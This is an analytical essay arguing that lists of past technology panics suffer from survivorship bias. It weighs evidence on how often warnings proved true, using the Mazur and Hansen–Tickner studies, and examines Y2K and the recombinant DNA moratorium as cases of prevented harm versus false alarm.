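# Survivorship bias and the argument that AI will be fine because past technologies were

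## What is the argument that past technologies turned out fine, and who makes it?

People who make the argument from past technologies infer that fears about AI are probably overblown because fears about earlier technologies were. Railways are a stock example. When trains were new, the story goes, people warned that passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Passengers could breathe normally, railways spread, and the warning now looks silly. Proponents add similar cases, then ask why warnings about AI should be any more accurate.

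Critics usually say the argument suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. The standard example is from the Second World War. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician in a Columbia University research group that advised the US military, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that returned. Holes in a returning bomber showed where it could be hit and still fly home. Bombers hit in the worst places, such as the engines, tended not to return, so engine damage was rare among the planes available to inspect. Adding armour where those planes had the most holes would have protected the wrong parts. Critics think lists of old technology scares are biased in the same way as the sample of returning planes.

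### Who makes the argument

Much of the material for this argument comes from Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about technology panics, meaning widespread public alarm about a new technology, whether or not the alarm was justified. The site's stated aim is to educate people about the history of technophobia, on the theory that looking back at old fears is "the best antidote to fear of the new". Its backers support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", so the collection is openly partisan. Its newsletter carries endorsements from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls it "invaluable" for putting present-day panics in perspective, and from Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher. Ng lists electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio as beneficial inventions that caused alarm, and wonders whether the site will one day feature the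 current statements about human extinction from AI.

The third endorsement comes from Marc Andreessen's essay "AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023 through his venture capital firm, a16z. He writes that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and he names electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet. He then concedes, in a part that people who quote the essay tend to leave out, that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", often the same technologies that brought enormous benefits. He also grants that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He objects to panics because they inflate what may be a legitimate concern until nobody can deal with the serious part sensibly.

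The essay also relies on history less than its reputation suggests. Andreessen mainly answers the fear that AI will kill everyone by calling it a category error. He argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. That argument would be no stronger or weaker if every past panic had been justified. He relies on history most when he discusses jobs. He points to the outsourcing scare of the 2000s and the automation scare of the 2010s, and notes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. He explains that machines raise productivity, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work. He accepts one common fear about AI outright, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm.

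Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument the same month at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto. He spoke against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat (a threat of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). LeCun told the audience that Socrates opposed writing because he thought people would lose their memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press for fear of losing control of dogma, and that the Ottoman Empire banned the press and by some accounts hastened its own decline. He also brought up the trains and the breathless passengers, in answer to his opponent Yoshua Bengio's claim that AI is unlike anything before it. The Ottoman example is meant to make a separate point, that excessive caution also does harm.

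Much more capable AI systems have arrived since 2023, and people still regularly make this argument. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, states the conclusion in its headline: "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026), a commentary distributed by Real Clear Wire the same month, compares fear of AI to the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Its subheading also calls for some care: "The nation needs to modernize, but safely".

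*AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026), a September column by an Anglican priest who worked on Y2K in Britain's Cabinet Office, also uses Y2K as an example. Pitcher takes another from Pessimists Archive: SATAN, a 1990s network-security program that people expected to cause fraud and chaos in financial markets. He adds nuclear power, once the business of "Bond villains in white coats" and now, in his view, one of the cleanest sources of energy. He says SATAN did no harm because it was "a controlled tool", and Y2K passed quietly because officials like him "were on top of it". So he expects regulated markets to keep AI safe, as they have nuclear power stations. His argument is much more conditional than the claim that alarm about technology is always misplaced.

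### Three versions of the argument

These writers make at least three versions of the argument, and a single writer often switches between them. The versions need quite different support.

The first concerns benefits:

1. Most past technologies did people more good than harm.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So AI will probably do more good than harm.

A 2026 commentary in The Washington Times makes this argument. Its writer says the real question is whether a technology leaves everyone better off, and finds "ample guidance" in a history that runs from farming and iron to ships, weapons and movable type. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they've always been* makes a stronger claim. When an MIT professor objected that nobody can prove technology will always turn out well, the columnist replied that perhaps nobody can, but in the history of mass technology adoption it always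 has. He argues that pessimists fix on one harm and fail to imagine how societies and markets will adapt, and that big technological changes take longer than people expect, which leaves time to bring them under control. These reasons matter because a pattern with a known cause is a better guide to the next case than a count of past successes. Critics can challenge them, however, because adaptation takes time and AI may leave less of it.

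To support the benefit version, one would need a list of technologies compiled without regard to how they turned out, including those that people banned or abandoned, which the phrase "mass technology adoption" excludes. One would also need a way to weigh good against harm. Even a favourable result would not show that the warnings were mistaken. Cars have been a great benefit by most accounts, but they kill more than a million people a year, so anyone who predicted in 1900 that they would kill on a vast scale was right.

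The second version is about the warnings themselves:

1. Most past warnings about new technologies proved wrong.
2. The warnings about AI are warnings about a new technology.
3. So the warnings about AI are probably wrong.

Higgins (2026) defends a modest form of this argument, limited to employment, in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. He calls fears that progress will destroy jobs "usually misplaced" and cites farming, where modern techniques eliminated most of the labour without causing widespread unemployment. The argument is probably strongest on employment, because people have made much the same forecast for two centuries and statisticians measure employment. But a good record on jobs bears only indirectly on whether AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

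James A. Lewis goes much further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He treats the alarm about AI as one more panic and holds that every earlier one was mistaken. His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, early-1970s claims that the earth could not sustain four billion people, and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Few of these are warnings about a technology, so Lewis has changed the reference class (the past cases to which a new one is compared) from technology scares to predictions of catastrophe in general. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he regards as the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe.

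The pandemic example shows how much the result depends on scoring. Lewis counts the 2019 prediction as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years, which is roughly the number of officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths, which includes deaths not recorded as Covid, is about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. On that figure, the forecaster was much closer than Lewis allows. A fair test of the warnings version would therefore need a list of warnings made before the outcome was known, each specific enough to check, and a scoring rule fixed in advance. It would also need to separate false alarms (warnings of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted) from harms that people prevented because of the warning.

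LeCun's example of the printing press shows the difference between claiming that past technologies were beneficial and claiming that the warnings about them were wrong. The Church feared that it would lose control of dogma, and within a century of Gutenberg it had lost that control over much of northern Europe, with a great deal of help from printed pamphlets. Its warning was accurate, even though most people now think the press was well worth having. The example therefore supports only the claim about benefits.

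The third version turns from the record to the people raising the alarm:

1. People are prone to panic about new technologies, whether or not they are dangerous.
2. So the existence of alarm is weak evidence of danger.
3. So widespread alarm about AI should not by itself make anyone much more worried.

Lewis agrees, and points to a bias in human cognition that gives scary stories larger audiences than happy ones. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* blames news coverage, fear appeals and "threat inflation", but grants that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics are level-headed. Some writers also cite self-interest. Pitcher suspects that AI companies talk about doom to attract attention and investment. Andreessen, in the a16z essay, divides the people calling for restrictions into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the two groups that supported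 Prohibition.

This version reaches a much weaker conclusion than the others. It claims only that alarm about a technology is uninformative about its danger, not that AI is safe. Testing this would mean comparing how often people panic about dangerous technologies with how often they panic about harmless ones. Showing that most alarms are false is not enough. Suppose that 10 out of 100 technologies are dangerous, and that people panic about 9 of those 10 and about 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 30 of the 39 panics, or 77 per cent, are false alarms. Yet a technology that sets off a panic has a 23 per cent chance of being dangerous (9 in 39), against 10 per cent for technologies in general, so a panic should more than double the listener's concern.

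Alarm would carry no information only if people panicked about dangerous and harmless technologies equally often. Andreessen's claim that *every* technology that matters has caused a panic would meet this condition, if true. But it would also weaken the argument, because if every technology draws warnings, clippings of past warnings add nothing to the observation that those technologies turned out fine. The case for calm would then depend on the benefit version. The claim about panic also doesn't answer anyone who gives reasons for thinking AI dangerous, since those reasons are good or bad whatever the public mood.

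### Why start from a track record at all

There is a serious case against setting aside this history and judging AI only on its merits. People who judge a single case by its details tend to ignore the base rate, meaning the share of similar cases that have the feature in question, and their judgements are less accurate as a result.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in a 1973 experiment that people largely ignore proportions when they have a description to judge by. They gave volunteers short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. Some volunteers were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Their answers should have been quite different but were nearly the same. Even when a sketch fitted both professions equally well, volunteers in both conditions answered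 about 50 per cent. Without any sketch, they used the proportions correctly. A detailed scenario of AI catastrophe or AI abundance could easily have the same effect on a reader.

Some evidence suggests that attending to base rates improves real forecasts. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues gave randomly chosen participants less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, including how to find comparison classes and start from their base rates. The trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the untrained ones. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't all be attributed to base rates. The questions also mostly concerned events within a year or so, for which comparable cases are easier to find than for AI.

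A forecaster can start from a base rate and move far from it in response to specific evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of comparable warnings had proved right, and someone then found evidence about AI that was ten times more likely to appear if the danger was real than if it was not. The probability that the danger was real would rise to about one in three. Defenders of the argument can accept this and still reasonably insist that anyone presenting a frightening scenario state the probability they started from.

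The figure has to come from a count that includes failures, however. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a team he worked with on a high-school textbook about decision-making. The members all expected to finish in roughly two years. He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken. Fox replied that none had finished in under seven years, and that about 40 per cent had never finished. Kahneman's team took eight years. If Fox had considered only finished textbooks and forgotten the teams that gave up, he would have put the failure rate at zero.

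## Do lists of past panics leave out the warnings that came true?

Lists of past technology panics usually leave out the warnings that came true, because their compilers are looking for fears that now seem foolish. In 2023, soon after Andreessen's essay and the Munk Debate, stepanlos, a user of an effective altruism forum, raised this objection in *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*. The post calls Andreessen's and LeCun's reasoning the "Argument from Overestimation": people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI. This is close to the warnings version of the argument.

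The usual examples offered to show that people overestimate the risks of new technologies are fire, writing, printing, trains and computers, which all turned out safe enough to keep. Anyone who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport was right, but airships are left off the list, as are the food additives that turned out to cause cancer. The examples therefore support only a narrower premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*, which is nearly true by definition. Applying this premise to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to show. This is why the post says the argument begs the question.

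The charge of circularity is a little too strong. Andreessen and LeCun assert the broad premise, which assumes nothing about AI and could well be true. They haven't supported it, because examples chosen for their outcome can't show how often that outcome occurs. But a biased sample is a more ordinary fault than a circular argument, and a better sample could fix it.

The post's author doubts that anyone could, arguing that the broad premise could hold only if most technologies were safe from the start, or if inventors and institutions judged risk very accurately. The author rejects the first possibility because it would make the existence of regulators hard to explain. But a society would want regulators even if only one product in fifty were dangerous, so their existence is weak evidence that most technologies weren't safe from the start.

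A commenter on the post objected that technologies became safe because engineers kept correcting them. For example, many vehicles burned before designers worked out how to contain engine fires. The author replied that one could just as easily start from airships and conclude that AI is probably unsafe and impossible to improve. That is a fair point about lists, but a list of failures doesn't refute the commenter's explanation of why other technologies succeeded. The commenter also accepted the explanation's main limit, which is that people can correct their early mistakes with AI only if they survive them.

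### What a single example can prove

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked a cruder form of the argument, which he called a "coffeepocalypse", in 2024 after reading a thread about rulers who had feared coffee. He asked what an old fear about coffee could show about AI. He replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, so AI might be more like those cases. He added that people have sometimes worried too little, as they did about tobacco and lead in petrol, both of which did enormous damage.

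Alexander considers several charitable readings of the coffee story. It may be meant to prove that warnings can be wrong, but that refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. It might instead be meant to remind readers of other panics they have heard of. That would help only if groundless panics had been more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts anyone has established this. He also admits that demanding such proof would rule out most of what people say in arguments.

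How much an example tells us also depends on how it was chosen. If one old fear were picked at random and proved groundless, that would be slight evidence that such fears usually are. But when a writer sets out to find a groundless fear, the result shows only that at least one exists, which readers already knew.

Alexander then noticed that he had admired an argument of the same form. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, often warns against confidence that superintelligent AI is impossible by telling a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In September 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But experts have also declared perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Russell's story should therefore carry very little weight with anyone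 who dismisses the coffee story entirely.

### Four kinds of case

A full record would sort technologies by whether anyone warned about them and whether serious harm followed.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Leaded petrol | Passengers suffocating on trains |
| **Nobody warned** | CFCs, before 1974 | The stapler |

Leaded petrol belongs in the top row even though Alexander uses it as an example of neglect. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that it would slowly poison the public, and people went on burning it for decades. Manufacturers put gases called CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans for more than forty years before chemists suspected that they were destroying the ozone layer.

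A list of failed warnings includes only the cases where people warned of harm and none followed. Calculating how often warnings fail also requires the warnings that came true. Judging whether alarm is a useful signal of danger further requires the cases where nobody gave a warning, both those where harm followed and those where it didn't. The list of failed warnings also mixes false alarms with harms that were averted.

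People can just as easily list only the warnings that came true. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the sequel, acknowledges that in every case in the first volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none that they thought suitable. Someone who read only the first volume would conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

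Some invented numbers show how much selection can hide. Suppose people have issued 100 warnings, and that a compiler's list picks up 90 per cent of the wrong ones but only 5 per cent of the right ones. Compare two possible histories:

| | 45 warnings wrong, 55 right | 90 warnings wrong, 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong warnings on the list | 40.5 | 81 |
| Right warnings on the list | 2.75 | 0.5 |
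| Share of the list that is wrong | 94% | 99% |

A reader who saw only the lists of past panics could hardly tell a history in which most warnings were right from one in which nine in ten were wrong.

A wrong warning is 18 times as likely as a right one to get onto the list (90 divided by 5), so selection multiplies the odds that a warning is wrong by 18. In the first history, odds of 45 to 55 become nearly 15 to 1. A reader who knew this factor could divide by it to recover the true odds, but in practice nobody knows it. If the compiler had favoured wrong warnings by only two to one, a list that was 94 per cent wrong would mean that about 88 per cent of all warnings had been wrong. If the compiler includes only wrong warnings, the list will be 100 per cent wrong whatever the history was.

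Two hundred clippings of groundless fears still prove that there were at least that many, and they may show how such fears spread. But calculating the share of warnings that were groundless also requires a count of those that came true.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

The closest thing to a fair count covers health scares. Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, wanted to know how to recognise a true warning early. For his 2004 book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he used 31 cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 list of technologies that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971. They include fluoridation, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. Lawless chose his cases because they were controversial, and scientists have since changed their minds about many of them, so his list is less open to hindsight than a collection of funny clippings.

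Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to Resources' review of *True Warnings and False Alarms*. So about 42 per cent were wrong, close to the 45 per cent in the first invented history. With only 31 cases, the true share of valid health warnings could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40 and 75 per cent, even if the cases were a random draw from all such warnings. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all of them are mistaken.

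The valid warnings also tended to look different from the start. They more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a citizens' group, and warnings from such research were valid more than twice as often as the others. A warning was also more likely to be valid if it appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health threats.

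Warnings that journalists or supporters had worked hard to publicise, however, were right about as often as warnings that got routine coverage. This gives some support to the view that the volume of alarm about AI is weak evidence of danger, but it is an equally good reason not to dismiss a warning because its supporters exaggerate.

These signs are only rough guides. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT in 1962, was a trained scientist but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers also remembered other recent scares, including a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Both of Mazur's signs counted against her warning, yet *Resources* calls it arguably the most important case in the political development of the environmental movement. The signs are mixed for AI. Some warnings come from leading university researchers,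 but advocacy groups repeat them, and they come amid many other worries about AI. Many are also arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, rather than reports of finished research.

Because Lawless looked for controversies, warnings that everyone ignored are missing from the sample. A reviewer for *Choice*, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, says no comparable study exists of unheeded warnings that later proved true. Adding only these would raise the share of valid warnings, but a fair search would also find warnings that people ignored because they were nonsense, so it isn't clear whether the share would rise or fall.

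### The 88 alleged mistakes

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 alleged cases in which governments had regulated a danger that did not exist, and accepted four as genuine. They collected the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts. Many came from authors who thought that regulators were too cautious.

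Their definition requires that regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, and that later evidence shows, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the activity did not pose that risk. The table in Hansen and Tickner's later chapter sorts the cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
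| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977 the US required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those cancers does not apply to humans. US regulators also stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. The other two accepted cases don't concern a technology. One was a crop disease in 1971 that did less damage than officials expected. The other was the 1976 swine flu campaign, in which the US government planned to vaccinate the whole population but stopped after about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and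 people who were vaccinated had a higher rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox welcomes their attempt to count false positives but rejects their scoring, objecting that they label highly uncertain risks as "real". He says they treat regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and count a risk as real because nobody has found a safe level of exposure. By these criteria, he argues, even a risk that does not exist could be classed as real, which might explain why so few false positives turned up.

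The authors replied in the same issue. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner grant that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. They say their method is open enough for others to repeat, and remain confident that genuine false positives are rare. Cox's complaint looks reasonable for at least one entry in their table, where they list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, in the same category as asbestos and PCBs, though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

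The undecided cases affect the total even more. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Under such a demanding standard, many false alarms would stay in the "jury is still out" category indefinitely. If all 32 cases in that category were harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to 36.

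The count also leaves out 11 alarms that no government acted on. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but the argument from past technologies is about warnings. The 11 include just the kind of scare that its proponents have in mind, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Another is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which reduced vaccination in Britain although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. At least one of the 11 alarms was true, because the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, did cause serious infections. But adding all 11 to the 36 would bring the total to 47, or just over half of the 88. The list is therefore compatible with a share of false alarms anywhere from 5 to 53 per cent.

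None of these percentages measures how often warnings are false. The researchers started with cases that somebody had already called a mistake, so they left out true warnings that nobody disputes and false ones that nobody complained about. Four in 88 is the share of complaints about over-regulation that they upheld. Regulators had also filtered the warnings. If regulators are slow to act on weak evidence, as Hansen and Tickner suggest, they will seldom regulate an imaginary danger, even if people warn them about many.

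The two studies also disagree about the warnings they both cover. Hansen and Tickner's table cites Mazur's book as a source for seven of the alleged mistakes, and they accepted none of the seven. One is the cranberry scare, which Resources describes as false and Hansen and Tickner leave undecided. Even with decades of hindsight, careful researchers can evidently judge the same warning differently.

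### Who decides that things turned out fine

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether a warning was right. This is true of warnings about coffee houses, as it is of the Church's fear of the printing press. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people were using them to spread sedition. In July 1789, two days before the storming of the Bastille, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy. Kings who feared that coffee houses would help revolutionaries were partly right. The fear seems comical now mainly because most people today are glad those revolutions happened.

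algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 blog post, argues that this is typical. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people value memorising less. In the author's view, television and the internet also damaged people's ability to read complex works. People have since got used to many such changes. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and only about 10,000 forty years later, so there is little doubt about the textile workers. The effect of television on reading is much harder to separate from everything else that changed at the time.

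algon33 concedes that the old pessimists got many details wrong and often predicted the ruin of society when they should have predicted something smaller. algon33 also thinks most of the changes were worth it, but adds that our ancestors might disagree and think that people who no longer recite poetry or sing together have lost something important.

Even a complete list of warnings would leave a bias, because the people who judge whether a technology turned out well have usually grown up with it, and it has helped to form their tastes. They are unlikely to be troubled much by the loss of a skill they never had. A partial remedy is to ask first whether the predicted change happened, and only then whether it was bad. By that method, the prediction that rail passengers would suffocate counts as wrong, while the handloom weavers' fears count as correct, however much the rest of the country gained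 from cheap cloth.

The problem is smaller for warnings that AI will kill large numbers of people, since hardly anyone would come to see that as an improvement. It is greater for warnings that people will lose skills by relying on AI or let it make their important decisions. If those came true, people who had grown up with AI might not mind, and might cite the warnings as examples of needless panic.

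## Were the feared disasters false alarms, or were they prevented?

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the danger was imaginary or somebody dealt with it. Successful prevention tends to make the danger look as if it was never serious, which emergency planners call the preparedness paradox. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, used Y2K to explain it in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). Programmers repaired the computers, nothing much happened on 1 January 2000, and people decided that the repairs had been an overreaction. Commentators on AI disagree about Y2K in the same way. Smith treats it as a scare, while Pitcher treats it as a job that officials like him did well.

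People whose predictions failed can also use the paradox as an excuse. The economist W. Brian Arthur mocked this excuse in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), with a parable he offered as the last word on Y2K. A German town hires rat preventers at great expense just before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers demand to know what they paid for. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* makes the same point with tiger repellent sold in New York, which seems to work only because the city has no tigers to repel.

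Disasters can also be avoided by luck. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people who hear about a near miss, such as a hurricane that could easily have been a disaster, may come to underestimate the hazard.

Three questions help to separate an averted harm from a false alarm:

1. Did people who prepared less suffer more?
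2. Did testing find real faults before they could do damage?
3. Did people with no stake in the alarm confirm how the harm would come about?

Tiger repellent fails all three tests. Cities that don't use it have no tigers either, no tiger has been caught heading for Manhattan, and zoologists know of no way one would get there. The measles vaccine passes easily, because measles returns where vaccination rates fall. Most warnings about technology are harder to judge than these two cases.

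### Y2K

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, and few expected their programs to still be in use in 2000. A program that read "00" as 1900 would make errors in date calculations. In January 2000, for example, payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old and withheld the parents' child subsidy.

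Nobody seriously disputes this mechanism, and anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes what organisations found when they did. A Swedish nuclear plant's computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Martyn Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had an interest in showing that it was worthwhile, but these are specific findings by the organisations that owned the equipment.

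Thomas also compares two sister aluminium plants that ran the same control software. On the last day of 1996, the software at one plant failed because it couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year. The plant shut down and its equipment was damaged. Operators at the other plant, in Tasmania, received a warning and overrode the system by hand. This was a different date fault from the two-digit one, but the damage at the first plant shows what the Tasmanian operators averted.

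Some faults got through in 2000. A computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Without the repairs there would surely have been many more such errors.

The predictions of general collapse rested on the "embedded" chips inside lifts, pipelines and power stations. Testing suggested that this fear was exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the projection from tests had fallen to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), so the earlier figure was at least 2,000 times too high. Tests by the food company Kraft also suggest that faults were real but uncommon. Of the 832 industrial controllers it tested,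 83 used dates, and about three of those had a problem with 2000.

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The usual US figure of about $100 billion is a Commerce Department estimate, and two research firms put it at $134 billion and at $150–225 billion. Scientific American's *Y2What?* puts the worldwide cost at more than $250 billion. Other worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, the highest from a Newsweek journalist. Thomas admits that the evidence for the worldwide totals is poor.

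#### The countries that did little

The best argument that much of this money was wasted comes from places that spent less. A commentary in The Conversation acknowledges that sceptics can point to South Korea, Russia and many small businesses, which did little and still avoided disaster. The Australian economist John Quiggin adds Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. His paper *The Y2K scare* (2005) concludes that most of the spending achieved nothing and that, outside a few critical systems, the right policy was to "fix on failure", meaning to repair faults only when they appeared. Quiggin had said so in the Australian press before 2000, so his view carries more weight than one formed in hindsight.

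The Conversation replies that software companies issued their patches worldwide, so the work of careful organisations also protected careless ones. Thomas explains how this could work. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4. Instead it fell to a few cents as companies built automatic tools, which countries that started late could use. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign operations, and that many organisations abroad set their clocks back, ran equipment by hand or kept extra staff on duty overnight.

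Quiggin finds this reply inconsistent. Officials had advised that engineers must check vast numbers of individual devices, and a patch written abroad would not check the lifts in Italy. If Italy could safely rely on other countries' work, he asks, why didn't Australia do the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion?

He is probably right about the devices but less so about the software. Patches and cheap tools could well have helped late starters fix faults in their accounting systems, but they can't explain why so few embedded chips failed in countries that hardly checked them. Those chips were evidently not very dangerous, as tests in late 1999 had already indicated.

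Italy is also a weaker comparison than it first appears, because its spending was still substantial. One set of estimates for 1999 puts it at $97 per telephone line, about half the American figure of $195. South Korea did have failures, but they were small. A court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and about 900 families lost their heating. Governments and companies probably hid other failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had found many there. But a collapsed power grid is much harder to hide than a billing error, so under-reporting doesn't vindicate the predictions of catastrophe.

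#### Whether the spending was reasonable

The committee judged the money well spent because, on the evidence of 1998 and early 1999, the consequences of inaction were too dire to justify a lesser effort. The $100 billion spent was about 1 per cent of US output in 1999, which was a little under $10 trillion. By rough arithmetic, a 10 per cent chance of losing a tenth of a year's output would have been enough to justify the spending, provided that the repairs removed the whole risk and that nothing cheaper would have done so. Quiggin disputes the second condition. He thinks that repairing the critical systems and watching the rest would have removed nearly all the danger for much less money.

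He also explains why few managers chose that course. A manager who skipped the repairs would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if systems broke down, while one who overspent could always say the repairs had prevented failures. Neither Australia nor the United States carried out a proper evaluation afterwards. Almost everyone who has since judged the question had already taken a side, including the committee, which had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare.

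The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas says that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat to some extent. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, still calls himself vindicated, but he told commenters that for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, the problem was "a big deal" and the repairs a success. Y2K was therefore both an averted harm, in the software that ran payrolls, laboratories and banks, and a false alarm about the end of civilisation, so a list that records it as only one of these is half wrong.

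### Recombinant DNA

Engineers knew what the Y2K fault was and argued about its size, but the biologists who first moved genes between species didn't know whether there was any danger. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to other DNA that could carry it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Berg discussed the hazards with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and he put off inserting the virus into bacteria.

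In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes their species lacked, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, says that nobody knew the risks for certain.

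About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to defer the riskiest experiments and resume most of the work under precautions matched to the suspected danger, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in 1976.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH then tested the fear directly. They inserted the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although polyoma itself infects mice readily. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature far more often than they had thought. From 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, until most experiments needed no special approval.

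Almost everyone had observed the moratorium, so there was no country without precautions to compare against. The comparison became possible when the rules were relaxed and laboratories did countless experiments under the lighter ones. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of these experiments had harmed public health. By the definition used here, the fear of tumour-carrying gut bacteria was almost certainly a false alarm.

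The letter's concern about drug-resistant bacteria has held up better than its other concern. These bacteria are a confirmed danger, mostly because of the overuse of antibiotics, and NIH rules still require special approval for experiments that would make a microbe resistant to a drug doctors need against it.

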